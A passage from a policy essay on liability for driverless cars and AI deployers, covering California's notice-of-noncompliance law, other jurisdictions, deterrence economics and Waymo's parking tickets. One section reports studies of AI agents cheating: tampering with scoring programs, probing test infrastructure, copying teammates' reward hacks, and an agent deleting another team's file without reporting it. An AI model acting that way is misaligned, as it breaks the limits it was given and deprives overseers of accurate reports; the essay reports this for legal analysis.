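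The council objected to using traffic court, not to fining companies. It wanted an administrative process at the DMV instead, which could have included a civil penalty. California already handles parking tickets this way, and companies pay them. The legislature adopted the administrative process but left out the penalty. The council withdrew its opposition on August 28 because the bill no longer involved the courts.

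Ting gave a further reason to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, saying that tickets would just become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies. Human drivers worry about points on their licenses, but no company goes out of business after three points. He wanted the DMV to get data about what was going wrong and said, "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies." He had also consulted the California Highway Patrol.

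Peter Finn of the Teamsters, which represents many commercial drivers, replied that ordinary Californians would also like a "courtesy note" instead of an expensive ticket. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, welcomed the data but blamed the industry's power in Sacramento. The council's letters show that the courts had asked for a process outside traffic court and had been discussing one with Ting's office, the Highway Patrol and the DMV, though the companies may well have preferred the notice.

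Ting's argument shows that a fine may not be enough. It is a weaker argument against having any fine, because the state could have both fined the company and collected the data.

### What happens after a notice

Section 38752 could not take effect until the California DMV wrote regulations. The department adopted them on April 28, 2026, and police have been able to issue notices since July 1. The rules for commercial fleets are in the department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

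Suppose an officer in Oakland sees an empty robotaxi run a red light. If she stops the car, she must state her name and department, as she would to a human driver. She then fills in a form, confirms on it that the car was driving itself, and leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers. She may also hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If she doesn't stop the car, she has 72 hours to send copies of the form to the company and the DMV.

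The company must send the notice or its contents to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the form for priority review, the company has 24 hours. The statute counts the 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but lets the department choose another timeframe. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers had worried about notices arriving late by mail. A company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule, though it must keep its contact details accurate.

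The department can then ask for video, sensor data and the software's steering and braking commands. It can also send a "preliminary information notice", which requires the company to identify all incidents of the same type, give the software version and describe what it has done to prevent another. In the earlier example of a faulty update that made a fleet run 1,000 red lights, an officer who saw one of them could lead the department to the other 999, which an ordinary traffic ticket would not do. But the department has to choose to ask, and the regulations don't require it to investigate any particular notice.

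Press reports have often described these notices as tickets, as in ABC7 News' headline *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) added to the confusion by announcing that police could now "cite AV companies for moving violations," though further down it correctly describes a process for issuing notices. No court convicts anyone, and neither section 38752 nor the regulations attach a fine to a notice, so a company that receives 50 notices for running red lights owes the state nothing for them.

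Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reported critics' complaint that AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, or to one that fails to pass it on. Under the regulations, the DMV may suspend or revoke the permit of a company that breaks any deployment rule, which at least on paper covers failing to pass on a notice. The same powers apply only indirectly to a company that receives a notice.

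### Restricting, suspending and revoking permits

A manufacturer needs a deployment permit to run a commercial driverless service in California. Until 2026, the DMV's only sanction was to suspend or revoke the permit, which was too drastic for most traffic violations. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation noted that by April 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company, had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver. The new rules let the DMV impose smaller restrictions when a problem doesn't call for full suspension. It can cut the number of cars in an area, limit the roads, weather or hours in which they drive, or require a test driver or support worker in the car.

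The grounds for suspending or revoking a permit include misleading the department, ignoring its requests for information, losing insurance, and any other good cause to find that the company's operations pose an unreasonable risk. Running a red light is not itself a listed ground, so to sanction a company after a notice, the department has to conclude that the violation shows a wider danger. Section 38752 forbids it to presume this from the notice alone.

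The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before it acts. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once, and the company then has five days from receiving the order to request a hearing. The department must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. At the hearing, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue.

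These powers resemble strict liability because the department does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, but their purpose is to address the risk the cars pose now. The department must lift the restriction once the company satisfies it that the problem is fixed. A fleet that ran 1,000 red lights in March and installed a good repair in April could therefore avoid any penalty for March, even though a taxi driver could not clear her record by promising to look more carefully.

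The sanctions are also poorly suited to single violations. If one car makes one illegal U-turn, as in San Bruno, shutting down the fleet would be absurd, and even banning night driving would be excessive, so the department will probably do nothing. A human driver would be fined for the same turn, though some might think doing nothing is the right response to one U-turn.

The regulations partly address the earlier problem of violations that seem right by requiring manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey the Vehicle Code "except when necessary" to make people in the car or on the road safer. A company that received a notice because its car crossed a solid line to get around a crash could cite this exception. The exception is broad, however, and leaves the company to decide beforehand when breaking a rule is safer.

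### The attempt to bring tickets back

In 2026 Assemblymember Tri Ta tried to restore the citation with Assembly Bill 2193. His first version would have cited the car's registered owner if nobody was in the driver's seat. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2193 (Ta)* (2026), another staff analysis, objected that the owner would pay for mistakes made by technology someone else built. It recommended citing the technology's manufacturer, as AB 1777 had once done, and Ta amended the bill.

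The amended text in CalMatters' *AB 2193* (2026) assigned citations by the car's level of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a human ready to take over, while Level 4 and 5 cars do not need one. The manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 car would get the citation whenever the car was driving itself. The driver of a Level 3 car would get the citation but could argue in defense that the technology was responsible. If the court agreed, the citation would move to the manufacturer.

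This is a sensible way to prevent another case like the one in Tempe, where only the safety driver faced charges. But the driver has to prove what a company's software did, probably without access to the company's data, and few people would go to that trouble over a traffic ticket.

The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill but wanted repeated violations to lead to suspension or revocation of the permit. Otherwise, it warned, citations could become "just another cost of doing business." Ting had used almost the same words to explain why he dropped citations. The unions' conclusion follows better from the premise, because if a fine is too small to matter to a large company, the natural remedy is to increase the penalties as violations accumulate.

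Both policy committees passed AB 2193 with no votes against it. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2193 (Ta)* (2026) then raised two problems. The DMV would have to write new regulations, which regularly costs more than $150,000, and pay for them from a nearly insolvent fund. The Highway Patrol also warned that officers would not know whether to issue a citation or a notice. On May 14, 2026, the committee held the bill, which kept it from a floor vote. The Highway Patrol's concern seems easy to address, since a bill could make every citation count as a notice too.

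### Texas, Arizona and Florida

Under section 545.453 of the Texas Transportation Code, adopted in 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator when the system is driving, for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law. This applies whether or not the owner is in the car. The system counts as licensed to drive. If a robotaxi runs a red light in Austin, the company that owns the system gets the ticket, and the state has to prove only what it would prove against a human driver. The maximum fine for most such offenses is $200.

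The rule is clear for a company that owns its cars and software, but less clear for a private buyer. The automated driving system consists of hardware and software, and the buyer would typically own the sensors but license the code. A court would have to decide whether the buyer or the developer owns "the system". If it chose the buyer, he would have to pay fines for driving he cannot change.

In 2025 Texas added a permit system. Since late May 2026, companies have needed authorization from the state's DMV to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The department can suspend or withdraw the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas therefore has both of the tools that California considered: tickets for individual violations, such as running a red light, and action by the department against fleets that keep committing them.

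Before a company operates a fully autonomous vehicle without a human driver in Arizona, section 28-9702 of the state's statutes requires it to file a written statement with the transportation department. The company must acknowledge that the vehicle can comply with traffic law, and that the company may receive a citation or other penalty if the vehicle does not. This avoids the Texas question about who owns the software, because the company that signed the statement is the one penalized. Of these laws, Arizona's is the closest to a rule that makes the deployer liable for putting the system on the road.

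Under section 316.85 of Florida's statutes, by contrast, an engaged automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator" of the vehicle, even when nobody is in it. The rule settles whether a driverless car needs a licensed human, which was much of its purpose. But if a robotaxi makes an illegal turn in Miami, the operator on the ticket is software, which has no address or bank account, and the section does not name a company to pay in its place.

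Florida's red-light camera law sends the bill to the registered owner, so a fleet company might pay for a violation that a camera recorded but not for the same violation seen by a police officer. Florida gives the software a legal role, which is in effect one part of the legal actorship that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. It lacks the other part, a rule that makes some person or company responsible for what the software does.

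California's Vehicle Code has also long defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle with an empty driver's seat as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage." In a robotaxi, that could mean the company, one of its employees or perhaps a passenger who presses a button to start the ride. The definition didn't help the officers in San Bruno because it doesn't specify who receives the ticket.

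### France, Germany and Britain

Under an April 2021 ordinance that changed France's traffic code, a driver is not criminally responsible for offenses resulting from the car's driving while its automated system is in control and working within its conditions of use. The driver becomes responsible again after taking back control, or after failing to do so by the end of the transition period that follows a takeover request. While the system is in control, the manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary killing or injury, but only if the prosecution proves fault as defined in the French penal code, such as carelessness in designing the system.

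The article on manufacturers covers deaths and injuries but does not mention a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone. France had been stricter about road tests. Under a 2019 law, the holder of a testing permit must pay the fine when a test vehicle commits a minor traffic violation while driving itself, and the state needs to prove fault only when someone is hurt. This division between small fines and serious crimes is reasonable, and it is similar to the one Sayre wanted for public welfare offenses.

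Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act divides the duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a "technical supervisor", a person who monitors the vehicle remotely and can switch it off. The authorities can fine each party only for breaching its own duties, and German law generally punishes a regulatory offense only if the offender acted intentionally or negligently. If a driverless shuttle runs a red light and nobody neglected a duty, nobody owes a fine, though the authorities can still act against the vehicle's operating permit.

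This follows from how Germany treats human drivers. Germany fines the driver for speeding, and if the police can't identify the driver, they can't simply fine the owner instead, as Chicago and the Netherlands do. For parking violations, the owner may at most have to cover the cost of the proceedings. Making the deployer of a driverless car strictly liable for fines would therefore be a larger change in Germany than in Texas.

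German law also covers the double-parked van. A driverless vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must bring itself to a safe stop. The technical supervisor can then assess and approve a way around the obstacle. Because a person makes the decision, a court can judge whether that person took proper care. The drawback is that the vehicle may block the street while it waits.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 almost entirely abandons traffic tickets for self-driving cars. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", has immunity for how the car drives itself. Each authorized vehicle must have a company responsible for it, called the "authorised self-driving entity", and journeys with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator. Under the act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offense if a person were controlling it.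 Authorities can therefore record a violation without deciding whether the car, or anyone at the company, had a guilty state of mind.

The transport secretary can respond to infractions with civil sanctions, including compliance notices (orders to put something right), redress notices and monetary penalties. The company can make its case before a sanction takes effect, and can appeal. Like California's regulator, the British regulator can look for the cause of a violation, but it can also fine the company.

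The act makes a company criminally liable only if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety information it is required to provide. The prosecution does not have to show that the company meant to deceive, but the company has a defense if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The offense is more serious if the false information contributes to a death or serious injury.

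There is good reason to treat reporting failures more severely than driving errors. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own faults can do little if the reports are false, and a company has far more control over its reports than over what a car does at a busy junction. Most of this system is not yet in use. The government planned to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of passenger services under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026.

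### Which of these laws are strict liability offenses

Only Texas makes driving violations by the system strict liability offenses in the full sense. Most traffic violations there are misdemeanors punishable only by a fine, the state generally does not have to prove any mental state, and section 545.453 treats the system's owner as the operator. The owner can contest the facts and might argue necessity, but proving that it took care is not a defense.

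Arizona is equally strict about fault, but it treats most ordinary traffic violations as civil matters, so the company pays without being convicted. Florida's underlying rules are also strict, but section 316.85 does not name a person or company to which they apply. California's notice carries no penalty, so it does not count as an offense by the manufacturer. The May 2024 draft would have created strict liability in California.

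In Britain, giving false safety information is a strict liability crime with a due diligence defense, but the offense does not cover bad driving. The civil sanctions for infractions do not require proof of intent, and the regulator decides whether to impose them. In France, the offenses of killing and injury require fault, as do fines in Germany.

| Law | Who answers | Is fault needed? | Sanction | Defense |
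|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 38752 | Manufacturer | No, for a notice | None for the notice; possible permit restriction, suspension or revocation if the DMV finds a risk | Dispute the violation; show that the problem is fixed |
| California, May 2024 draft (not enacted) | Manufacturer | No | Traffic citation, and repair of software errors within 60 days | Contest the citation; none based on care |
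| Texas, section 545.453 | Owner of the automated driving system | No | Criminal fine, usually up to $200; separately, loss of authorization | Contest the facts; perhaps necessity |
| Arizona, section 28-9702 | Company that filed the statement | No, for ordinary violations | Traffic citation, usually civil | Contest the facts; none based on care |
| Florida, section 316.85 | The software, as operator; no company named | No, for ordinary violations | Unclear; owner may pay for camera violations | Unclear |
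| France, 2021 ordinance | Manufacturer, for involuntary killing or injury | Yes | Criminal penalties | No fault, or the system was not in control |
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | Manufacturer, keeper or technical supervisor, each for its own duties | Yes, for fines | Regulatory fine; action against the operating permit | No intent or negligence |
| Britain, traffic infractions | Authorized company or licensed operator | No proof of intent | Compliance notice, redress notice or monetary penalty | Representations and appeal |
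| Britain, false safety information | The company, and in some cases its managers | No, for the company's basic offense | Criminal penalties | Due diligence |

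## The argument from deterrence

Assemblymember Phil Ting dropped traffic tickets from his California bill partly because he expected driverless car companies to treat them as a cost of doing business. The argument from deterrence also starts from the premise that companies treat penalties as costs, so a legislature can make breaking a rule more expensive than preventing the violation. A company has a reason to avoid that cost whether or not anyone there was careless, so the state does not need to prove carelessness.

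The argument has five premises:

1. Deployers can lower the rate at which their systems break rules.
2. Courts cannot easily judge whether a deployer took enough care.
3. The penalty is the right size.
4. The penalty does not stop companies from looking for violations and reporting them, or from deploying useful systems.
5. The deployer can pay.

Fining deployers would be pointless if they could not affect how often their systems break rules, as it was pointless to fine Lim Chin Aik, who had no way of knowing about the order he broke. And if courts could easily judge whether a deployer had taken care, an ordinary negligence rule would provide much of the same deterrence.

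### What deployers can control

A company that uses AI agents chooses which model they run on, and that choice seems to greatly affect how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent.

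The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, and a deployer that switched from the worst to the best could expect much less cheating on tasks like these.

It could not infer that its agents would break the law less often by the same proportion. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. That is bad work, but no regulator would fine a company for it. A system can also break the law without cheating, as when a pharmacy's AI system mistakes one tablet for another. For agents, cheating and lawbreaking probably overlap, since an agent that ignores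 a boundary to finish a task may also ignore a legal one, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. But the scores don't measure how often agents break the law, and they provide no evidence about driverless cars.

Deployers can also change how a model behaves after they have chosen it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records individually. The models cheated 33.0 percent of the time with no instruction against cheating, and 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A deployer would therefore have to test its instructions on the model it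 uses.

How a deployer arranges its agents also affects how often they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. A company that catches an agent cheating but leaves the attempt in a shared record may therefore find other agents copying it.

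No deployer can currently expect to prevent every violation. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. But deterrence requires only that spending more on prevention reduces violations, and there is good evidence that it does for AI agents.

### The right size for a penalty

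A deployer that cares about profit compares the cost of preventing a violation with the penalty it expects to pay, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting one. If police catch one violation in ten, a $200 fine costs the deployer $20 per violation on average. To make the deployer bear the full harm, the state has to correct for the violations it misses:

penalty = harm ÷ probability of detection

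Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat this adjustment as one of the basic questions of law enforcement.

Suppose one in every 50,000 crossings on red by the restaurant chain's rented delivery robots causes an injury worth $1 million. The average harm per crossing on red is $20. If the city catches one in ten, the right fine is $200. Suppose also that the robots cross on red 10,000 times a year, and that better software costing $100,000 a year would reduce this to 2,000. The software would prevent $160,000 of harm a year, so the chain ought to buy it. Whether it does depends on the fine and the detection rate.

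| Fine | Crossings caught | Average cost to the chain per crossing | Fines the software would save each year | Does the chain buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 10 | $20 | $160,000 | Yes |
| $50 | 1 in 10 | $5 | $40,000 | No |
| $200 | 1 in 50 | $4 | $32,000 | No |
| $1,000 | 1 in 50 | $20 | $160,000 | Yes |
| $200 | All | $200 | $1,600,000 | Yes |

In the last case the fine is too high. The chain would pay up to $1.6 million for software that prevents $160,000 of harm, or it might stop using robots. This is a realistic danger because robots record their own movements. If the city starts collecting those records, it should reduce the fine to $20.

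Even with the right fine, the chain will not prevent every violation. Suppose eliminating the remaining 2,000 crossings would cost another $90,000 a year. They cause only $40,000 of harm, so the chain will keep paying fines for them. On this theory it should, because the city's alternative is to make it spend $90,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm. Someone who thinks that companies should simply obey the law will find this conclusion hard to accept.

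*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) argues that the state should set its penalties so that a company's total expected cost, including civil damages and market losses, equals the harm. If every injured cyclist already sued the chain and recovered in full, a $200 fine on top would charge it twice for the same injuries. A legislature should therefore reduce the fine to account for these other costs, though usually not to zero, because many victims never sue.

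Legislatures rarely know either number in the formula. Texas did not base its usual $200 maximum for traffic offenses on the detection rate for robotaxis. A city could estimate that rate by comparing a sample of driving logs with the tickets its officers wrote. It has no similar way to estimate the rate for an AI agent that works inside a company's computers. That rate may be close to zero, in which case the formula would produce an enormous penalty.

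### How much to deploy

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, made the best-known economic argument for strict liability. He distinguished how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Suppose drivers always take due care but still occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under a negligence rule they pay nothing for those accidents, so they ignore that risk when deciding whether to make a trip, and some will drive on a whim. Under strict liability they pay for every accident they cause, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the expected harm.

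The same reasoning applies to businesses through prices. Under a negligence rule, taxi firms that take due care have no liability costs, and competition keeps their fares low. Passengers then take more rides than they would if fares covered the cost of accidents. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of accidents, so passengers take fewer rides.

Suppose a court would consider a restaurant chain careful once it had bought $100,000 software for its delivery robots. On one route, across a wide road with low evening sun, the robots still cause an average of $1 of harm per delivery, and the chain earns 60 cents on each. Under negligence, the chain doesn't have to pay for that harm, so it keeps the route. Strict liability would make it pay, turning the 60-cent profit into a 40-cent loss, so it would have to raise the price, find another way across or give up the route. If customers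 will pay a dollar more, the deliveries are worth making despite the risk.

A court could in theory treat using a bad route, or running too many robots, as carelessness. Shavell concluded that courts seldom do this because they would need to know too much. To decide how many miles a person should drive, for example, a court would have to weigh the value of each trip to her. He added that the same problem affects anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a firm's research into safety technology. Under negligence, a firm has too little reason to pay for this research because courts won't consider whether it did so.

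This also supports the premise that courts can't easily judge care. To judge even the software purchase, a court must know what the software costs and how many crossings it would prevent, and it must do the same for every other precaution. Under a strict rule, the state needs to know only the harm and the detection rate, because the chain knows its own costs and can work out which precautions are worth taking.

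The premise is weaker for some decisions about AI than for others. If a hospital used a model for billing that had cheated in most of its public tests, when other models almost never did, a court could reasonably ask why, and it could judge the answer without much engineering knowledge. A court would find it much harder to judge whether a robotaxi company simulated enough junctions before an update. As independent testing improves, negligence will become easier to apply to the choice of a model, but probably not to how many agents a company runs or what it uses them for.

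Shavell's case for strict liability in tort has a limitation that fines largely avoid. He proved that when victims can also prevent accidents, no rule based on the victim's losses and each side's care makes everyone behave efficiently. Injurers and victims would each have to bear the whole loss, but in a lawsuit the victim receives whatever the injurer pays. A fine goes to the state, so the chain can pay for the full expected harm while a cyclist, who gets none of the money, still has every reason to watch for robots. Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses this idea, proposing that the owners of self-driving cars that collide pay damages to the state. The drawback is that injured people need compensation, and if the cyclist can also sue, part of the problem returns.

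Some opponents of strict liability argue that it should apply only to unusual activities and that using AI will soon be ordinary. Courts generally require an activity to be uncommon before they impose strict liability in tort. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that this requirement is a mistake. His earlier reasoning about how much people drive doesn't depend on driving being rare. If anything, there is more harm for the law to reduce when an activity is common.

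### When a fine becomes a price

The argument from deterrence depends on fines reducing violations, which they do not always do. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began charging 10 shekels, then less than $3, when a parent was more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. At the centers with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine.

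The fine was small, and a supporter of the penalty formula would say it was far below the cost of keeping a teacher after hours. That could explain why the fine didn't help, but not why it made things worse. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Another of their explanations is that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

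The second explanation applies more easily to companies. A robotaxi company is unlikely to feel guilty about an illegal U-turn the way a parent feels guilty about a tired teacher, though its engineers might. But the company may be careful because it does not know how a regulator will react to repeated violations. If a state announced that each violation cost $50 and had no other consequences, the company could conclude that it had overestimated the danger. A legislature that introduces fines should therefore keep the regulator's power to restrict a permit, and make clear that the regulator can use it even after the company pays the fine.

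Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied a closer comparison in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). They followed more than 200 large American pulp and paper mills in the 1990s to see what happened after a regulator fined one for discharging too much pollution into water. The Clean Water Act allows civil penalties without proof of fault, so these companies were strictly liable for breaking a rule. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, because mills that had not been fined saw that the regulator was willing to fine and became more careful.

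Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect on the paper mills. This suggests that California's notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine, may not deter violations either, although the threat to a robotaxi permit is more serious than a warning letter to a mill.

For large, licensed fleets, the mills are better evidence than the parents, but they had two features that many AI deployers lack. Mills have to measure their own discharges and report them regularly, so the regulator misses few violations. There were also few enough mills that each could notice what happened to the others. Robotaxi companies could be in the same position if the law made them report violations. The thousands of small businesses that use AI agents for paperwork could not, and if one clinic were fined, the rest probably wouldn't notice.

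### Companies that stop looking

Strict liability can also give companies a reason not to look for their own violations. The law professor Jennifer Arlen is the best-known source of this objection, which she made about crimes by employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Investigating staff may deter some of them, but it also uncovers crimes that the company must pay for. If the second effect is larger, the company does better by not investigating.

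In the robot example, the chain has 2,000 crossings a year after buying the software and expects to pay $40,000 in fines. Suppose it could halve the number of crossings by reviewing the robots' logs, at a cost of $5,000 a year. That would prevent $20,000 of harm. But the review would leave a record of the remaining 1,000 crossings, which the city could demand. At $200 each, the fines would total $200,000, five times what the chain expects to pay without the review, so it will not review the logs.

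Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make violations harder to commit, from what they call policing, which makes violations easier to detect and includes monitoring, investigating and reporting. Buying better software is prevention, and reading the logs is policing. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that strict liability works well for prevention and for getting companies to limit how much of a risky activity they do, but badly for policing. Although their main subject is deliberate wrongdoing, they say the same structure suits unintentional wrongs when the underlying rule is strict, as traffic rules are.

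Deterrence works somewhat differently when the wrongdoer is software. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that deterring corporate crime requires significant sanctions on individuals, and that the state must be able to detect the crime to impose them. When an AI system breaks a rule that nobody told it to break, there may be no guilty individual for the company to hand over. Monitoring might frighten a salesman into compliance, but with software it helps only if engineers use the results to fix something. Vaid's agents copied cheats they knew had been rejected, which shows that a fix can take more than a reprimand.

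Arlen's objection matters more when people other than the deployer are less likely to see the violation. Witnesses can see a robotaxi run a red light, and sometimes a camera records it, so the company gains little by not looking for the violation. But when a clinic's agent sends a patient's records to the wrong insurer, the clinic may be the only party that could find out. For violations like this, a strict penalty without any adjustment could easily reduce safety.

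Under the formula, the right fine for a crossing that the chain reports itself is $20, not $200, because the detection probability is one. The chain would then pay $20,000 for its 1,000 remaining crossings and $5,000 for the review. That is less than the $40,000 it pays now, so it would read the logs. The city would also need a separate, heavier penalty for hiding what the review found, similar to Britain's offense of giving false safety information about self-driving cars.

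Arlen and Kraakman prefer a more elaborate version for most cases. A company faces a high penalty, which the state reduces if the company has monitored, investigated and reported as the law requires. A company that has done all this still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection. Courts then have to judge whether the company met these duties, and strict liability was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment. But it is far easier to judge whether a company reported a violation within three days than whether it took all reasonable care.

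Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of a penalty severe enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an accounting partnership, can discourage monitoring within it, and that civil fines may deter better under some conditions. For AI deployers, their argument is a reason to prefer a civil penalty to a conviction that could make a company lose its license.

### Useful systems that nobody deploys

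In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) object that strict liability for AI is too punitive and would inhibit innovation. They worry especially about harm nobody could have foreseen, because a company can't estimate what it might owe for it. They propose a guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the AI industry, that would compensate victims who have little hope of winning in court.

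Erdélyi and Erdélyi make a legal argument about compensation and give no data on how much innovation would be lost. A fixed fine is much easier to plan for than damages for an unforeseeable injury. They also consider prolonged legal uncertainty as harmful to innovation as overly strict rules. By that standard, a published fine of $200 per crossing is better than waiting years for courts to decide what reasonable care requires of a robot. A shared fund would do little for deterrence unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

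A better version of the objection is that strict liability could discourage deployers from replacing people who break the rules more often than the AI system would. Suppose robotaxis run fewer red lights than the human drivers they replace. If only robotaxis were fined without proof of fault, some trips would go back to human drivers and more people would be hurt. Human drivers are already fined without proof of fault, so this is not a serious problem for red lights, but it could be in other fields. If a hospital pays for every billing error its AI agent makes, but only for deliberate or careless errors by its clerks, it has a reason to keep the clerks even if they make more mistakes. To avoid this, a legislature would have to apply strict liability to the clerks' errors too, or give the hospital credit for the errors the agent prevents.

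### Deployers that cannot pay

A penalty deters a company only up to the amount the company has to lose. Suppose a small operator with $15,000 in assets, rather than the restaurant chain, runs the robots. The operator would owe about $200,000 a year in fines without the better software and about $40,000 with it. Either amount would bankrupt it, so the fines give it no reason to pay for the software.

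Anna Alberini and David Austin looked for this effect in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1999). They compared accidents and spills of toxic substances under American state laws that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste and under those that required proof of negligence. Their results suggested, as the theory predicts, that strict liability had led some larger firms to leave riskier processes to smaller ones, which had few assets to lose and so were partly sheltered from liability. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of strict liability, because states choose their own laws, often in response to pollution they already have.

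Moving AI work into a small company would be easier than moving a chemical process there, since the work may need only an account with a model provider and a credit card. A large firm that wanted to make millions of automated calls could hire a contractor with no assets, and the contractor could close after the first penalty. Arlen and Kraakman justify fining companies partly on the ground that employees often can't pay for the harm they do. That reason is stronger for AI agents, which have no money at all, but fining the company behind the agent helps only if the company can pay.

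A legislature can require deployers to post a deposit before deploying a risky system, or to carry insurance with a premium that depends on their record. It can also collect fines monthly, before they grow beyond what a small operator can pay, and suspend the permits of operators that fall behind. These measures are not difficult to apply to robotaxis, which already need permits in California and Texas. When a contractor runs agents from a laptop, the state would do better to pursue the firm that hired the contractor.

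## What penalties on driverless fleets have shown

San Francisco has for years fined a driverless fleet for parking violations without asking whether anyone at the company was careless. An officer who could not cite an empty car for an illegal U-turn could still leave a parking ticket on it, and the company that owned the car had to pay. Parking tickets are the clearest existing test of strict liability for an AI fleet, although the fines are small and most of the violations are minor.

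### San Francisco's parking tickets

Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and the middle of July 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. In all of 2024, the company received 589 tickets and paid $65,065.

The fleet grew over the same period, which explains some of the increase. Waymo had about 300 cars in San Francisco in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*. Gazetteer SF gives figures for the wider Bay Area of more than 800 in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Dividing the tickets by the cars gives a rough rate:

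| Period | Tickets | Cars, roughly | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | 5.2 |
| January 1 to July 19, 2026 | 4,131 | 1,200 | 6.3 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the number of cars rose by about half and the number of tickets per day by about 80 percent. The real increase in tickets per car was probably steeper, because the two later fleet figures include cars that work in other Bay Area cities, where San Francisco's parking officers never see them. The fleet was also probably smaller in January 2026 than by the summer.

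This doesn't prove that the cars were parking worse, because each car may have been carrying more passengers and so making more stops. Tickets per stop would be the best measure, but no one can calculate it from the public figures. CBS News reported in late 2025 that Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County combined. If a quarter of those were in San Francisco, the company got about one ticket for every 700 rides, and the fines came to about 16 cents a ride.

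Comparing Waymo with human drivers is also difficult. The city issued 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, or about 2.4 for each of its nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, which is slightly more than Waymo's rate that year. But many of those tickets went to visitors, and a private car is parked most of the time while a robotaxi makes short stops all day. Human taxi drivers would be a fairer comparison, but they can drive off when they see an officer coming. As The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* points out, a Waymo has no driver for the officer to ask to move, so two fleets that parked equally badly could get very different numbers of tickets.

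### How Waymo has responded to the fines

A Waymo spokesman told Gazetteer SF that the company pays its tickets through a city program for fleets and is working to improve its parking (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). Waymo may well be trying, but the fines give it little reason to hurry, since they cost roughly $1.70 per car per day across a fleet of about 1,000 cars.

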